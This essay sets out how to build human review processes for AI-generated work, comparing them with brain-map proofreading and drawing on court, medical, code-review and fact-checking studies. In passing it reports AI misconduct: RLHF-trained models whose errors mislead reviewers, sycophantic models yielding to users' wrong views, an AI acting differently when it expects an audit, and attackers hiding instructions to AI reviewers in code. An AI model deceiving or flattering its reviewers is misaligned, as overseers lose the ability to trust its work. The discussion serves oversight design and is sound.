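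*ConnectomeBench2* illustrates how such mistakes could enter a training set. A little over half of the 401,170 samples in its first release came from real human edits, and software generated the rest as comparison cases. To get examples without a merge error, for instance, the software picked apparent branching points in neurons that people had already proofread. If the proofreaders overlooked a false merge at one of these points, the dataset labels it as correct, and a model trained on it learns to overlook similar ones.

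Joins have a similar problem. Some of the dataset's examples of segments that should stay apart touch the site of a real correction. FlyWire's proofreaders deliberately left most twigs unattached, so a neighbouring segment could belong to the same neuron even though nobody had joined it. A model trained on such a case would learn the project's policy on twigs as if it were anatomy.

The developers divided each map into cubes 50 micrometres across and assigned each cube to either training or testing, so a model can't score well just by remembering the same piece of tissue. But the same proofreaders may have worked in both sets of cubes. Keeping some proofreaders' decisions out of the training data would test whether a model had learned the other proofreaders' personal habits, but it would not expose mistakes that everyone makes.

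Human-level accuracy also depends on what the people could see. The students in the first *ConnectomeBench* judged about 50 examples of each kind from a few fixed pictures of the segments' shapes. Proofreaders can normally rotate the segments and follow a branch through the original images, so matching the students is a lower standard than matching people who have all the evidence.

Another safeguard is to use a checking method that doesn't learn from proofreaders. Jiang and colleagues designed Probe-EM to assess proposed joins without training on a team's past decisions, and report that it outperformed models trained on labelled examples. It will still have weaknesses, but they are less likely to match the proofreaders'.

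The best test uses evidence that neither the people nor the software relied on. Celii and colleagues had recordings of neurons' activity from the living mouse. They found 11 pairs of neurons that still shared at least four synapses after NEURD's corrections and that nobody had proofread by hand. The average correlation between these pairs' responses to images was 0.26, compared with 0.12 for pairs with a single synapse. Twelve strongly connected pairs that people had proofread showed the same pattern. Eleven pairs are too few to estimate an error rate, but false merges between unrelated cells would be unlikely to produce this result.

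## Building a review process for AI-generated work

People who check thousands of AI-written documents, code changes or decisions can follow much the same steps as a connectomics proofreading team. Evidence from courts, clinics and software projects directly supports some of these steps, while the others are still based mostly on the comparison with brain maps.

| Step | Evidence from outside connectomics |
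|---|---|
| Define errors by the harm they do | Examples from a court and a medical pilot, but no trial |
| Cut the work into units that people can check | A randomised trial and an experiment with programmers |
| Rank the units by risk | A trial of ranking by the AI's confidence; weighting by harm rests on analogy |
| Assign reviewers | Several experiments, plus records of code review |
| Audit a random sample | An audit of court judgments and a test with planted errors |
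| Automate above a measured threshold | Medical pilots in progress, with few results so far |
| Keep changes reversible | Mostly analogy |

### Ten thousand insurance claims

Suppose an insurance company's AI system has decided 10,000 claims and got 200 of them seriously wrong. The staff have time to check 1,000 claims, and they catch 80% of the errors they see. If they choose claims at random, they will see about 20 errors and catch about 16.

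Now suppose that software ranks the claims by risk, and the top 800 contain 120 of the errors, or 60%. The staff will catch 96 of these errors by checking those 800 claims. They can use the other 200 checks on a random sample of the remaining 9,200 claims.

Those 9,200 claims contain the other 80 errors, fewer than one in 100. The staff will find one or two of them on average, and about a quarter of the time they will find none. The company doesn't know the true number, so it has to work out what an empty sample means. If the error rate among these claims is p, each check finds an error with probability 0.8p, and:

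chance of finding none = (1 − 0.8p)^200

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.9%. Finding no errors in the sample is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 1.9%, but there could still be about 170 errors. The sample is more useful for detecting a serious failure in the ranking. If one in 20 of the unranked claims were wrong, the staff would have less than one chance in 3,000 of finding no errors.

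Even when the ranking works well, about 103 of the 200 errors survive. The staff checked 24 of these without catching them, and the rest are among the lower-ranked claims.

### Grading errors by harm

The company first has to decide what "seriously wrong" means. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) did this for debt cases in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. A default judgment is a ruling in favour of the person who sued, given because the other side never responded. With judges and court attorneys in Los Angeles, the team sorted possible defects into three grades: those that should stop the judgment, those that should reduce the amount owed, and those the creditor should fix by amending the paperwork.

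The team then audited 188 judgments that the court had already granted and found that 4% should not have been granted because of defects, 10% were for too much money, and 32% needed amendments. With a single error rate, a wrong address would have counted the same as a debt too old to collect.

Clear definitions also make reviewers' answers easier to use. The guidelines went through several revisions, and the law students who applied them answered "unclear" in only 11 of 8,400 judgments.

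In Utah, the health technology company Doctronic is testing an AI system that renews existing prescriptions. When its doctors disagree with the AI, the company grades the disagreement using a published scale of medical risk. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the early cases ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

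These examples show that organisations can grade errors by harm, but they don't measure how much this improves decisions. The best evidence of that is still the difference between counting voxels and counting synapses.

### Cutting the work into checkable units

It is hard to judge quickly whether a claim decision is right, but much easier to check whether the policy covers the treatment, especially if the relevant clause is already on the screen.

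An average case file at the Los Angeles court has about 55 pages, and Worledge and colleagues estimate that court attorneys have four minutes to check it against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge and colleagues' AI assistant goes through seven broader requirements one at a time. For each, it recommends an answer and highlights the supporting quotations and tables in the original documents.

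In a randomised trial with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest where people had to search through many documents, and there the assistant reduced errors by up to 62%. Both groups answered one requirement at a time, so the trial measures the benefit of bringing the evidence to the reviewer, but not the benefit of dividing up the case.

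An experiment by Singh and colleagues, described in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), gives more direct evidence that difficult units cause mistakes. In the experiment, 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to a program, and they accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Telling them that an AI or a person had written the code made no clear difference. A company might therefore gain more from asking its AI for simpler changes than from attaching a warning label to complicated ones.

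As with neurons, someone still has to look at a few claims as a whole to notice what is missing.

### Testing a ranking by confidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether an AI system can choose which cases people should check. They used 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models that careful human raters had labelled accurate or inaccurate. A separate AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was its most common answer, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave that answer.

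The AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. The 475 people the team recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% when they voted. The team then kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human vote for the rest.

| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 least confident |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Human vote alone | 80.6% | 71.3% |
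| AI verdicts, with the human vote on the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |

People did worse than the AI overall but better on the cases that were hard for the AI, so it made sense to send them only those cases. The team picked the threshold that worked best on these same sentences, so the improvement on a new batch would probably be slightly smaller.

The ranking placed about 111 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes (47%) in the 280 least confident sentences, which made up 15% of the total. A random selection of 280 sentences would have contained about a third as many.

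The insurance example assumes a much better ranking, in which 8% of the claims contain 60% of the errors. If the top 800 claims contained only about three times their random share, they would include 51 errors, and the staff would catch 41, still well over twice the 16 they would catch by checking 1,000 random claims. But a company that assumed its staff had caught 96 would badly underestimate how many errors remained. It should first have people label a random batch and count how many errors fall near the top of the ranking.

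Some evidence also suggests that selective warnings help in ordinary work. OpenAI and Penda Health, a primary care provider in Kenya, tested software that alerts clinicians only when they may be making a mistake. Across 39,849 patient visits, clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Here the AI was checking people, but deciding when to interrupt a busy expert is a similar problem.

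Neither study multiplied the chance of an error by the harm it would do. That part of the method still comes from Plaza's risk score for neurons.

### Measuring what reviewers catch

The 80% catch rate in the insurance example is probably too high. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in some of an AI's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors, including 29% of those off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

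With these rates, staff who checked the top 800 insurance claims would catch 53 errors instead of 96. They would also wrongly flag 68 of the 680 correct claims, so more than half of their objections would be mistaken, and someone would have to resolve every objection. If they then found no errors in a sample of 200 lower-ranked claims, the lower-ranked claims as a whole could still contain about 310 errors, compared with 170 before.

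Insurance rules leave less room for opinion than teaching does, so the real rate might be higher. A company can find out by planting errors of its own. It should also decide what happens when a reviewer has doubts, because the experts in the video test often recognised the AI's errors but rarely changed their own ratings. If a doubtful answer automatically puts a claim on hold, the reviewer's suspicion has an effect even if they do nothing more.

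Adding reviewers helps less than one might hope. In a cancer diagnosis experiment in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people working without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Pooling their answers raised this to 70.5%. If their mistakes had been independent, pooling would have raised it to 75.6%, so they got only about a third of the expected benefit.

People who had AI help while diagnosing scored 75.5% individually and 82.6% together. Shared software can make reviewers miss the same things, as happened with the list of suggested synapses, but in this experiment the AI help made their remaining mistakes more varied.

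Reviewing the top 800 claims again could still be a good use of the insurance company's time, because 24 errors remain after the first review. A second reviewer who caught 80% of these would find 2.4 errors per 100 checks, compared with 0.7 among the lower-ranked claims. This advantage disappears if the second reviewer catches less than about a quarter of the remaining errors. Even with a second review, the company would need to check some lower-ranked claims, because only those checks can show whether the ranking is working.

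### What to show reviewers

AI can help people review work, but it can also lead them to accept its mistakes. Jain and colleagues compared ten kinds of AI help. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. They did better when they saw only the search results and selected quotations, and the accuracy of the combined system rose from 89.3% to 91.3%.

As the raters gained practice, the quotations stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made the raters less accurate. A company that tests its review screen only on new staff could therefore choose a design that makes them less accurate once they have experience.

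*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) reports a similar result from people deciding which law a piece of online content might break. Some saw conventional explanations of the AI's answer, while others had "evaluative" assistance, which generally gives evidence for and against the possible answers. When the AI was wrong, people with evaluative assistance chose the correct law 28 percentage points more often.

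The court assistant did show its recommendations, and the law students still became more accurate, perhaps because they could compare each recommendation with a highlighted passage in seconds. A reviewer who has to repeat the AI's whole search to check its answer is much more tempted to accept it.

A list of suspected errors can also limit what people look for. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), programmers who started from an automated review found hardly any planted faults beyond those it listed. ChatGPT at the time missed more than half of the planted faults on average. Current models find far more, but reviewers could still miss errors that a list omits. It makes sense for people to examine part of the random sample without seeing the AI's suggestions.

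### Whether anyone reviews the work

Software projects provide the largest public record of people reviewing AI output. A programmer or AI agent proposes a change through a pull request, and others can comment before someone adds the change to the program. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub, a website where developers share code. About 61% received no review. Of the rest, AI systems alone reviewed 59%, people alone reviewed 10%, and both reviewed the remainder, so people helped review only about 16% of all the pull requests.

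The comparison looks different in projects that had both AI-written and human-written changes.

| In projects with both kinds of change | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pull requests with no review | 29% | 35% |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 30% | 31% |
| Share of reviewed pull requests with only human reviewers | 8% | 25% |
| Share of human comments that gave instructions to an AI agent | 26% | 2% |

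People were about equally likely to take part in reviewing either kind of change, but when an AI had written the change, many of their comments told an agent what to do next instead of assessing the code. Duma and colleagues also counted brief remarks such as "thanks" as human review, so even the second row overstates how much scrutiny the changes received. An organisation that wants to show that people check its AI's work should record what each person examined and concluded.

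Other findings from these records are less settled. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that studies of the dataset used by Duma and colleagues have reached opposite conclusions about review effort, depending on which agents and projects they included.

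Programmers say they review AI-written code more strictly than human-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with code review experience in 31 countries, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written change. If they still had doubts after reviewing, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. These figures reflect stated intentions, and the respondents may be more careful than reviewers on the average GitHub project.

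Some researchers think people should stop inspecting code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes that several AI agents review each change and approve it only if they agree. It acknowledges that a model may overlook the same security flaws it tends to create, and suggests using specialised models for security. It also warns that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agents in the code. A team trying this approach can have people audit a random sample of the approved changes.

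### Auditing work that people have already approved

In the audit of the 188 court judgments, as in FlyWire's blind audit, reviewers rechecked work that had already passed. The court needed this check because people respond in only 6% of debt collection cases in Los Angeles, so most wrong judgments produce no objection. An insurance company has a similar problem if few customers appeal.

Law students averaged 14.1 minutes applying the guidelines to each case, over three times as long as the court's attorneys had. Three students labelled each case independently, and the majority answer became the final label. This was worth doing because high agreement can be misleading. On one requirement, about the balance of the debt, the students agreed 92% of the time, but their kappa score, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.50 out of 1.

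The court sends up to 30,000 debt cases a year to its staff for review, so a 4% rate of major defects would mean over a thousand judgments a year that it should not have granted. Because the estimate comes from only 188 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%. That range is too wide to tell whether next year's reviews are slightly better, but it is enough to show that the court has a serious problem.

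Checking 200 random claims per batch also gives the insurance company only an imprecise estimate of the error rate. To show that fewer than 0.5% of the lower-ranked claims are wrong, the staff would have to check about 750 of them without finding an error, which would take most of their time. They could instead combine the samples from four batches, as long as neither the AI system nor the kind of claim changes between batches.

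### Loosening oversight in stages

The insurance company sends out 9,000 decisions that nobody has checked, so it is accepting them automatically, even if it never chose a threshold for doing so.

A threshold that works well for one purpose may be too loose for another. In the fact-checking trial, the system accepted 1,638 AI verdicts without human help, and about 125 of them (7.6%) were wrong. The threshold of 0.62 worked best for combining that AI with those people, but a company that could tolerate an error rate of only 1% would need a much higher threshold. It would also have to measure the error rate above that threshold, as the Autoproof team did before attaching orphan fragments.

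Utah's medical pilots loosen oversight as evidence accumulates. In one pilot, Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments. The company says this is the first time a US state has authorised an AI to issue initial prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

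The company has also limited how much harm the AI can do. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved treatments. It cannot prescribe oral medication or treat severe acne.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that the company needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state to reach each new stage. The final sample will be 10% of each month's prescriptions, according to ABC News, and a physician will also review every case that involves a side effect or that the AI refers to a doctor.

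The agreement target is a reasonable test for common problems. If physicians disagreed with 10% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, the AI would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements out of 100. The safety target is a much weaker test. A run of 100 patients with no serious event is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and a run of 500 with up to 0.6%. Serious reactions to acne creams are probably much rarer than that, so a flawed system could easily pass.

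Another Utah pilot uses larger samples and stricter targets. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that physicians check Legion Health's first 250 renewals before release and must agree with more than 98%, which allows at most four disagreements. They then review 1,000 after release and must agree with more than 99%, which allows at most nine. After that, there are random monthly tests.

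The result also depends on who decides that the AI was wrong. According to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*, physicians in the Doctronic pilot agreed with 91% of the AI's renewal decisions, but agreement rose to 97% after a second physician reviewed the cases. With a target of 95%, the system would fail before the second review and pass after it. If the second physician saw only the disagreements, the review could correct unfair objections to the AI but could not catch mistakes that the first physician had also made.

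Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that these results come from a small number of cases that the company's own physicians reviewed. The state has started an independent review. Five months into the pilot, physicians were still checking the AI's decisions, so there was no evidence yet of how well the later stages would work.

Responsibility also has to be clear before oversight is reduced. Utah's contract with Nolla Health, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and forbids the company from using its terms of service to avoid legal liability for harm caused by the AI. The contract doesn't remove the company's obligations under federal law, and the legal scholar Sara Gerke has questioned whether the system needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration.

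### Making time for corrections

Finding an error helps only if someone fixes it. In a brain map, a proofreader can often do both with one click, but in other kinds of work, fixing an error may take much longer than finding it.

Project Glasswing shows how far human review can fall behind AI output. Through this programme, Anthropic gives security researchers and software companies access to its AI models to find flaws that attackers might exploit. In October 2026, the company wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* that its models had found over 29,000 possible flaws, but its staff had been able to review only about 6,000.

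The table shows figures as of November 2 from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) and *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (EconoTimes, 2026). The public ledger lists only some of the possible flaws.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---:|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside reviewers had checked | 6,376 |
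| Flaws that those reviewers confirmed | 6,009 |
| Valid flaws in the public ledger, without duplicates | 5,276 |
| Ledger flaws reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Ledger flaws marked fixed | 217 |

The last figure understates what the project has achieved. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software. By the end of November, Anthropic had also confirmed fixes for 629 of 5,087 flaws in open-source projects, still only about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

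Outside reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the possible flaws they checked, but we can assume a similar rate for the other 31,590 only if the checked flaws were chosen at random. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities. One project is not enough to generalize from, but maintainers of other projects may also receive reports that are far less reliable than the 94.2% figure suggests.

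Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything. They get the reports sooner, but they have to check them as well as make the repairs.

The insurance company should plan time for corrections from the start. If a check takes five minutes, 1,000 checks take about 83 hours. If each of the 97 errors staff find takes an hour to correct, they need another 97 hours. Staff who have only 83 hours in total would spend all of them on the 1,000 checks and have no time to correct any errors. They would do better to make about 460 checks, starting with the riskiest claims, which would leave time to correct up to 44 errors.

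### Keeping decisions reversible

Some mistakes are much easier to undo than others. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. An insurer can pay a claim it wrongly refused, but a late payment may not help someone who has already missed an operation. The company can give more weight in its ranking to decisions that are hard to reverse, and have a person approve the most serious of them before they take effect.

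It should also keep records like those NEURD keeps of its edits. Then, if an audit finds that one version of the AI misread a common policy clause, staff can retrieve every affected claim. The studies of AI-written code and documents do not measure how much such records help.

Once physicians in Utah's acne pilot start to review prescriptions after the AI has issued them, a patient may have used a treatment for several days before anyone objects. That may be acceptable for a mild cream. Late review would be a poor arrangement for the Los Angeles court, where correcting a judgment would not by itself return wages a creditor had already taken.

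## Where AI-generated work differs from neuron images

Connectomics proofreaders have three advantages that people checking an AI-generated legal summary, program or insurance decision may not have. A brain image holds a fixed answer, the software's errors don't depend on what a reviewer finds convincing, and a team can undo a bad edit. Some of the differences call for small changes to the proofreading process, while others make parts of it unsafe to copy.

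### Fallible answer keys

A branch belongs to one neuron or another, but a summary can have several acceptable versions, and reviewers may disagree about which ones are good enough. Software seems easier to check because programmers can run tests on it, though the tests can also be wrong.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies widely used to compare models. Each problem describes a fault in a real project, and a model solves it if its fix passes hidden tests. Three software developers had reviewed each problem to remove unfair ones. *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to the benchmark by the research institute Epoch AI, gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the problems still had errors. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

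OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem never mentioned, so many correct repairs failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

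The models had also seen some of the answers during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is better evidence that it remembered the answers than that it could work them out.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers judged 249 of its 731 problems to be broken, while AI agents working under a researcher's supervision found 200. Some tests rejected good solutions and others accepted incomplete ones. By the time of the audit, the top pass rate was 80.3%, or about 587 problems. Only 482 problems were sound by the engineers' count, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken problems.

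Even a fair test may not measure what users want. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written ones that the same projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers didn't know who had written each change. After allowing for inconsistency in their decisions, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. They also rejected about 32% of the human-written changes. The AI models dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better, but maintainers will still disagree about human-written code.

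Connectomics doesn't have a perfect answer key either, but the Autoproof team could still estimate an error rate by recording the joins that proofreaders couldn't settle. People can do the same with AI-written work. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), researchers tried to lead AI models into repeating a false claim, and AI judges checked the answers. People reviewed 25 apparent false alarms, in which a judge had flagged an answer that avoided the false claim. In 22 cases, the judge had found a different, real error. Two were labelling mistakes, and one was unclear.

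A team should examine disagreements with its answer key before counting them as errors, because an audit that uses a key with 5% mistakes can't show that a system meets an error limit of 1%. It also helps to mix some previously accepted human work into the review queue, as METR did. If reviewers reject a third of that work, the team should recheck their rejections of AI work. Where there is no agreed answer, reviewers can count breaches of written rules as errors and record other objections as preferences.

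### Errors shaped by human approval

Segmentation software may join two neurons because the image is blurred, but it is not rewarded when a proofreader overlooks the mistake. Developers, however, train language models partly on human approval. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and a second model learns to predict the ratings. Training then pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters tend to miss a certain kind of mistake, training may reward it.

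Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people could check the work of two small models before and after RLHF. Reviewers had three minutes to check an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to check a program. RLHF hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes harder to catch. The share of wrong programs that reviewers accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the story experiment and from 46.7% to 70.2% in the other.

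The story results now look unreliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the stories very short. In about 87% of cases, the shortened text lacked enough information to answer the question. The model that predicted the ratings was not given the story, so it could reward only answers that sounded right. When the team repeated the training for one version with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with human reviewers or retrain the programming model, though they found that its training had also cut about a third of the problem descriptions short.

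Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on approval can encourage models to mislead people. The 2024 experiments are poor evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary training, but they suggest we should expect it when a model can't find the right answer and its training still rewards a persuasive one.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured how explanations affect people who can't check an answer themselves. They gave 125 people difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The table shows acceptance rates calculated from their results.

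| What people saw with the problem | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| The answer alone | 61% | 53% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| The answer and the model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| The answer and a summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

A one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Arguments on both sides helped them distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which fits the earlier result from people classifying online content. But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so even the gap between 58% and 47% could be due to chance.

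A reviewer can also influence the AI. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models agreed with users' wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models yield more often when their first answer was wrong, but they also abandon some correct answers. A reviewer who tells a model that a figure looks wrong therefore learns little when the model agrees. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found a related weakness in AI reviewers, which changed their judgments of answers more often when an objection included more reasoning, even if the reasoning was incorrect.

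*Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues that generative AI weakens the link between looking convincing and being true. A good review process shouldn't depend on that link. For example, a reviewer can check a quotation against the original document without judging whether the AI's argument is convincing. Reviewers should form a view from the evidence before they read the AI's case for its answer, and should ask the AI neutral questions.

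Tests with planted errors also need to change. A team should plant wrong answers that the model produced and earlier reviewers accepted, instead of inventing mistakes. It should repeat the test whenever the model changes and keep the test cases out of the model's training data.

An AI system that deliberately deceived its reviewers would be a harder problem. A connectomics team can assume that errors in a random sample resemble errors elsewhere, because the segmentation software doesn't respond to being audited. That assumption could fail if an AI system behaved differently when it expected a check. Unpredictable audits and records that the system can't alter would help, but a low measured error rate would still be less reassuring than it is for a brain map.

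### Hidden steps and irreversible actions

A proofreader can usually judge a proposed join from the tissue around it, and most of the neuron remains useful even if the decision is wrong. A long argument can fail because of one bad step. In Eyewire II, the average ganglion cell needed 55 edits. If each edit were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, 42% of the cells would contain at least one mistake, but many of those mistakes would affect only a small branch. An argument that needs all 55 of its steps, each as reliable as those edits, would have a 42% chance of an unsupported conclusion.

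Checking a few steps at random won't help much. If one of the 55 steps is faulty, someone who examines ten has only an 18% chance of looking at it. The fault may also be hard to see. Wen and colleagues describe arguments that were consistent throughout but rested on a subtle mistake about cause and effect, and faulty programs that passed every test the reviewers wrote. Those examples came from the training set-up that Chandna and colleagues criticised, but models trained in other ways could make the same kinds of errors.

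The contrast with neurons has exceptions. A neuron reconstruction that loses a main branch can lose whole groups of synaptic partners, while an argument with several independent lines of support can survive a bad step. A reviewer should therefore first identify the steps the conclusion depends on, then check them all. Software can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language. For other work, the AI can state what each step assumes, so reviewers can look for missing assumptions as well as false claims.

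Actions such as sending money, deleting records or emailing a customer are a bigger problem than arguments because they change something outside the document under review, and a later correction may come too late. By the same arithmetic as for automatic edits, if a mistaken deletion would add 10,000 minutes of work and a check takes one minute, automatic deletion makes sense only if the chance of error is below 0.01%.

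The MICrONS project also treated permanent and reversible steps differently. People supervised the slicing of the tissue, which nobody could repeat, but software made bulk edits that people could reverse. Organisations can let AI agents draft and test changes freely but require human approval for permanent actions. They can also make more actions reversible, for instance by holding a payment for a day or moving files to an archive instead of deleting them.

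### Rare failures that do most of the harm

A wiring diagram can tolerate many missing twigs, but a single wrong AI decision can cause most of the total harm. Suppose an insurer uses AI to decide 10,000 claims, and 200 of them contain errors that cost $500 each to correct, or $100,000 in total. If the insurer also wrongly refuses another claim, for urgent surgery, causing harm it later values at $5 million, that refusal accounts for 98% of the damage.

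Random checks are a poor way to find the refusal. If staff check 1,000 claims, the sample has a 10% chance of including it. If they notice 80% of the errors they see, they have an 8% chance of catching it. When reviewers find no failures, dividing three by the number of checks gives a rough upper limit on the true rate. None of the 25 apparent false alarms in *Eval-Pair Matrix* was a genuine false alarm, but by this rule the true rate could still be as high as 12%. To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 cases, reviewers would need about 30,000 checks without finding one.

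People found FlyWire's mirror-image error because they knew fly anatomy, not because they inspected a large random sample. The insurer can also target its search. If only 200 of its claims involve urgent treatment, staff can check all of them. This takes a fifth of the work of 1,000 random checks and has an 80% chance of catching the wrong refusal. Staff can also write difficult urgent-treatment claims to test the system before it handles real ones.

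This works only for dangers that someone has foreseen, so the company also needs to limit the harm an unforeseen failure can do. It could forbid the AI to refuse urgent treatment, much as Utah's acne pilot doesn't allow its AI to prescribe oral medication. It should also report severe failures separately, because an average error rate would hardly change if the wrong refusals doubled from one to two.

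### AI reviewers that share the author's mistakes

Since people can't read everything, many teams ask a second AI model to check the first. This helps much less if the two models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

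Shared mistakes can also make an AI judge too generous. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. One judge marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, compared with 67% for a more accurate rival.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how two sentences relate or which of two explanations fits a story. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) ran a similar test of 15 models on legal questions, and models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

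| Test | Models voting | Accuracy of the majority | Best single model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing an explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Some of the panels' poor showing comes from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones. But Kohli estimates that nine models of this quality would have reached about 94% on the first set if their mistakes had been independent. A common formula expresses the loss as a number of effective votes:

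effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of reviewers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The errors of Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.39 on the first set, so the models were worth only 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth fewer than 2.6.

These figures may exaggerate the problem for factual work. The correct answer in Kohli's tests was the majority view of 100 people, and many of the sentences were ambiguous. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose.

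Newer models share errors too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes. A mixed group of 11 models, including weaker ones, provided as much as 3.8 independent votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models. The mixed group did better on a second set of questions, about safety.

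Some tests find less overlap. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), three leading models checked whether AI agents had met detailed requirements. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks, though even this could be more than chance would produce. If overlap means the share of a pair's combined errors that both models made, the errors of two independent reviewers who were each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by about 5%. By the same measure, the errors of the three models in the test by Hossain and colleagues would overlap by roughly 40%, so the amount of overlap seems to depend heavily on the task.

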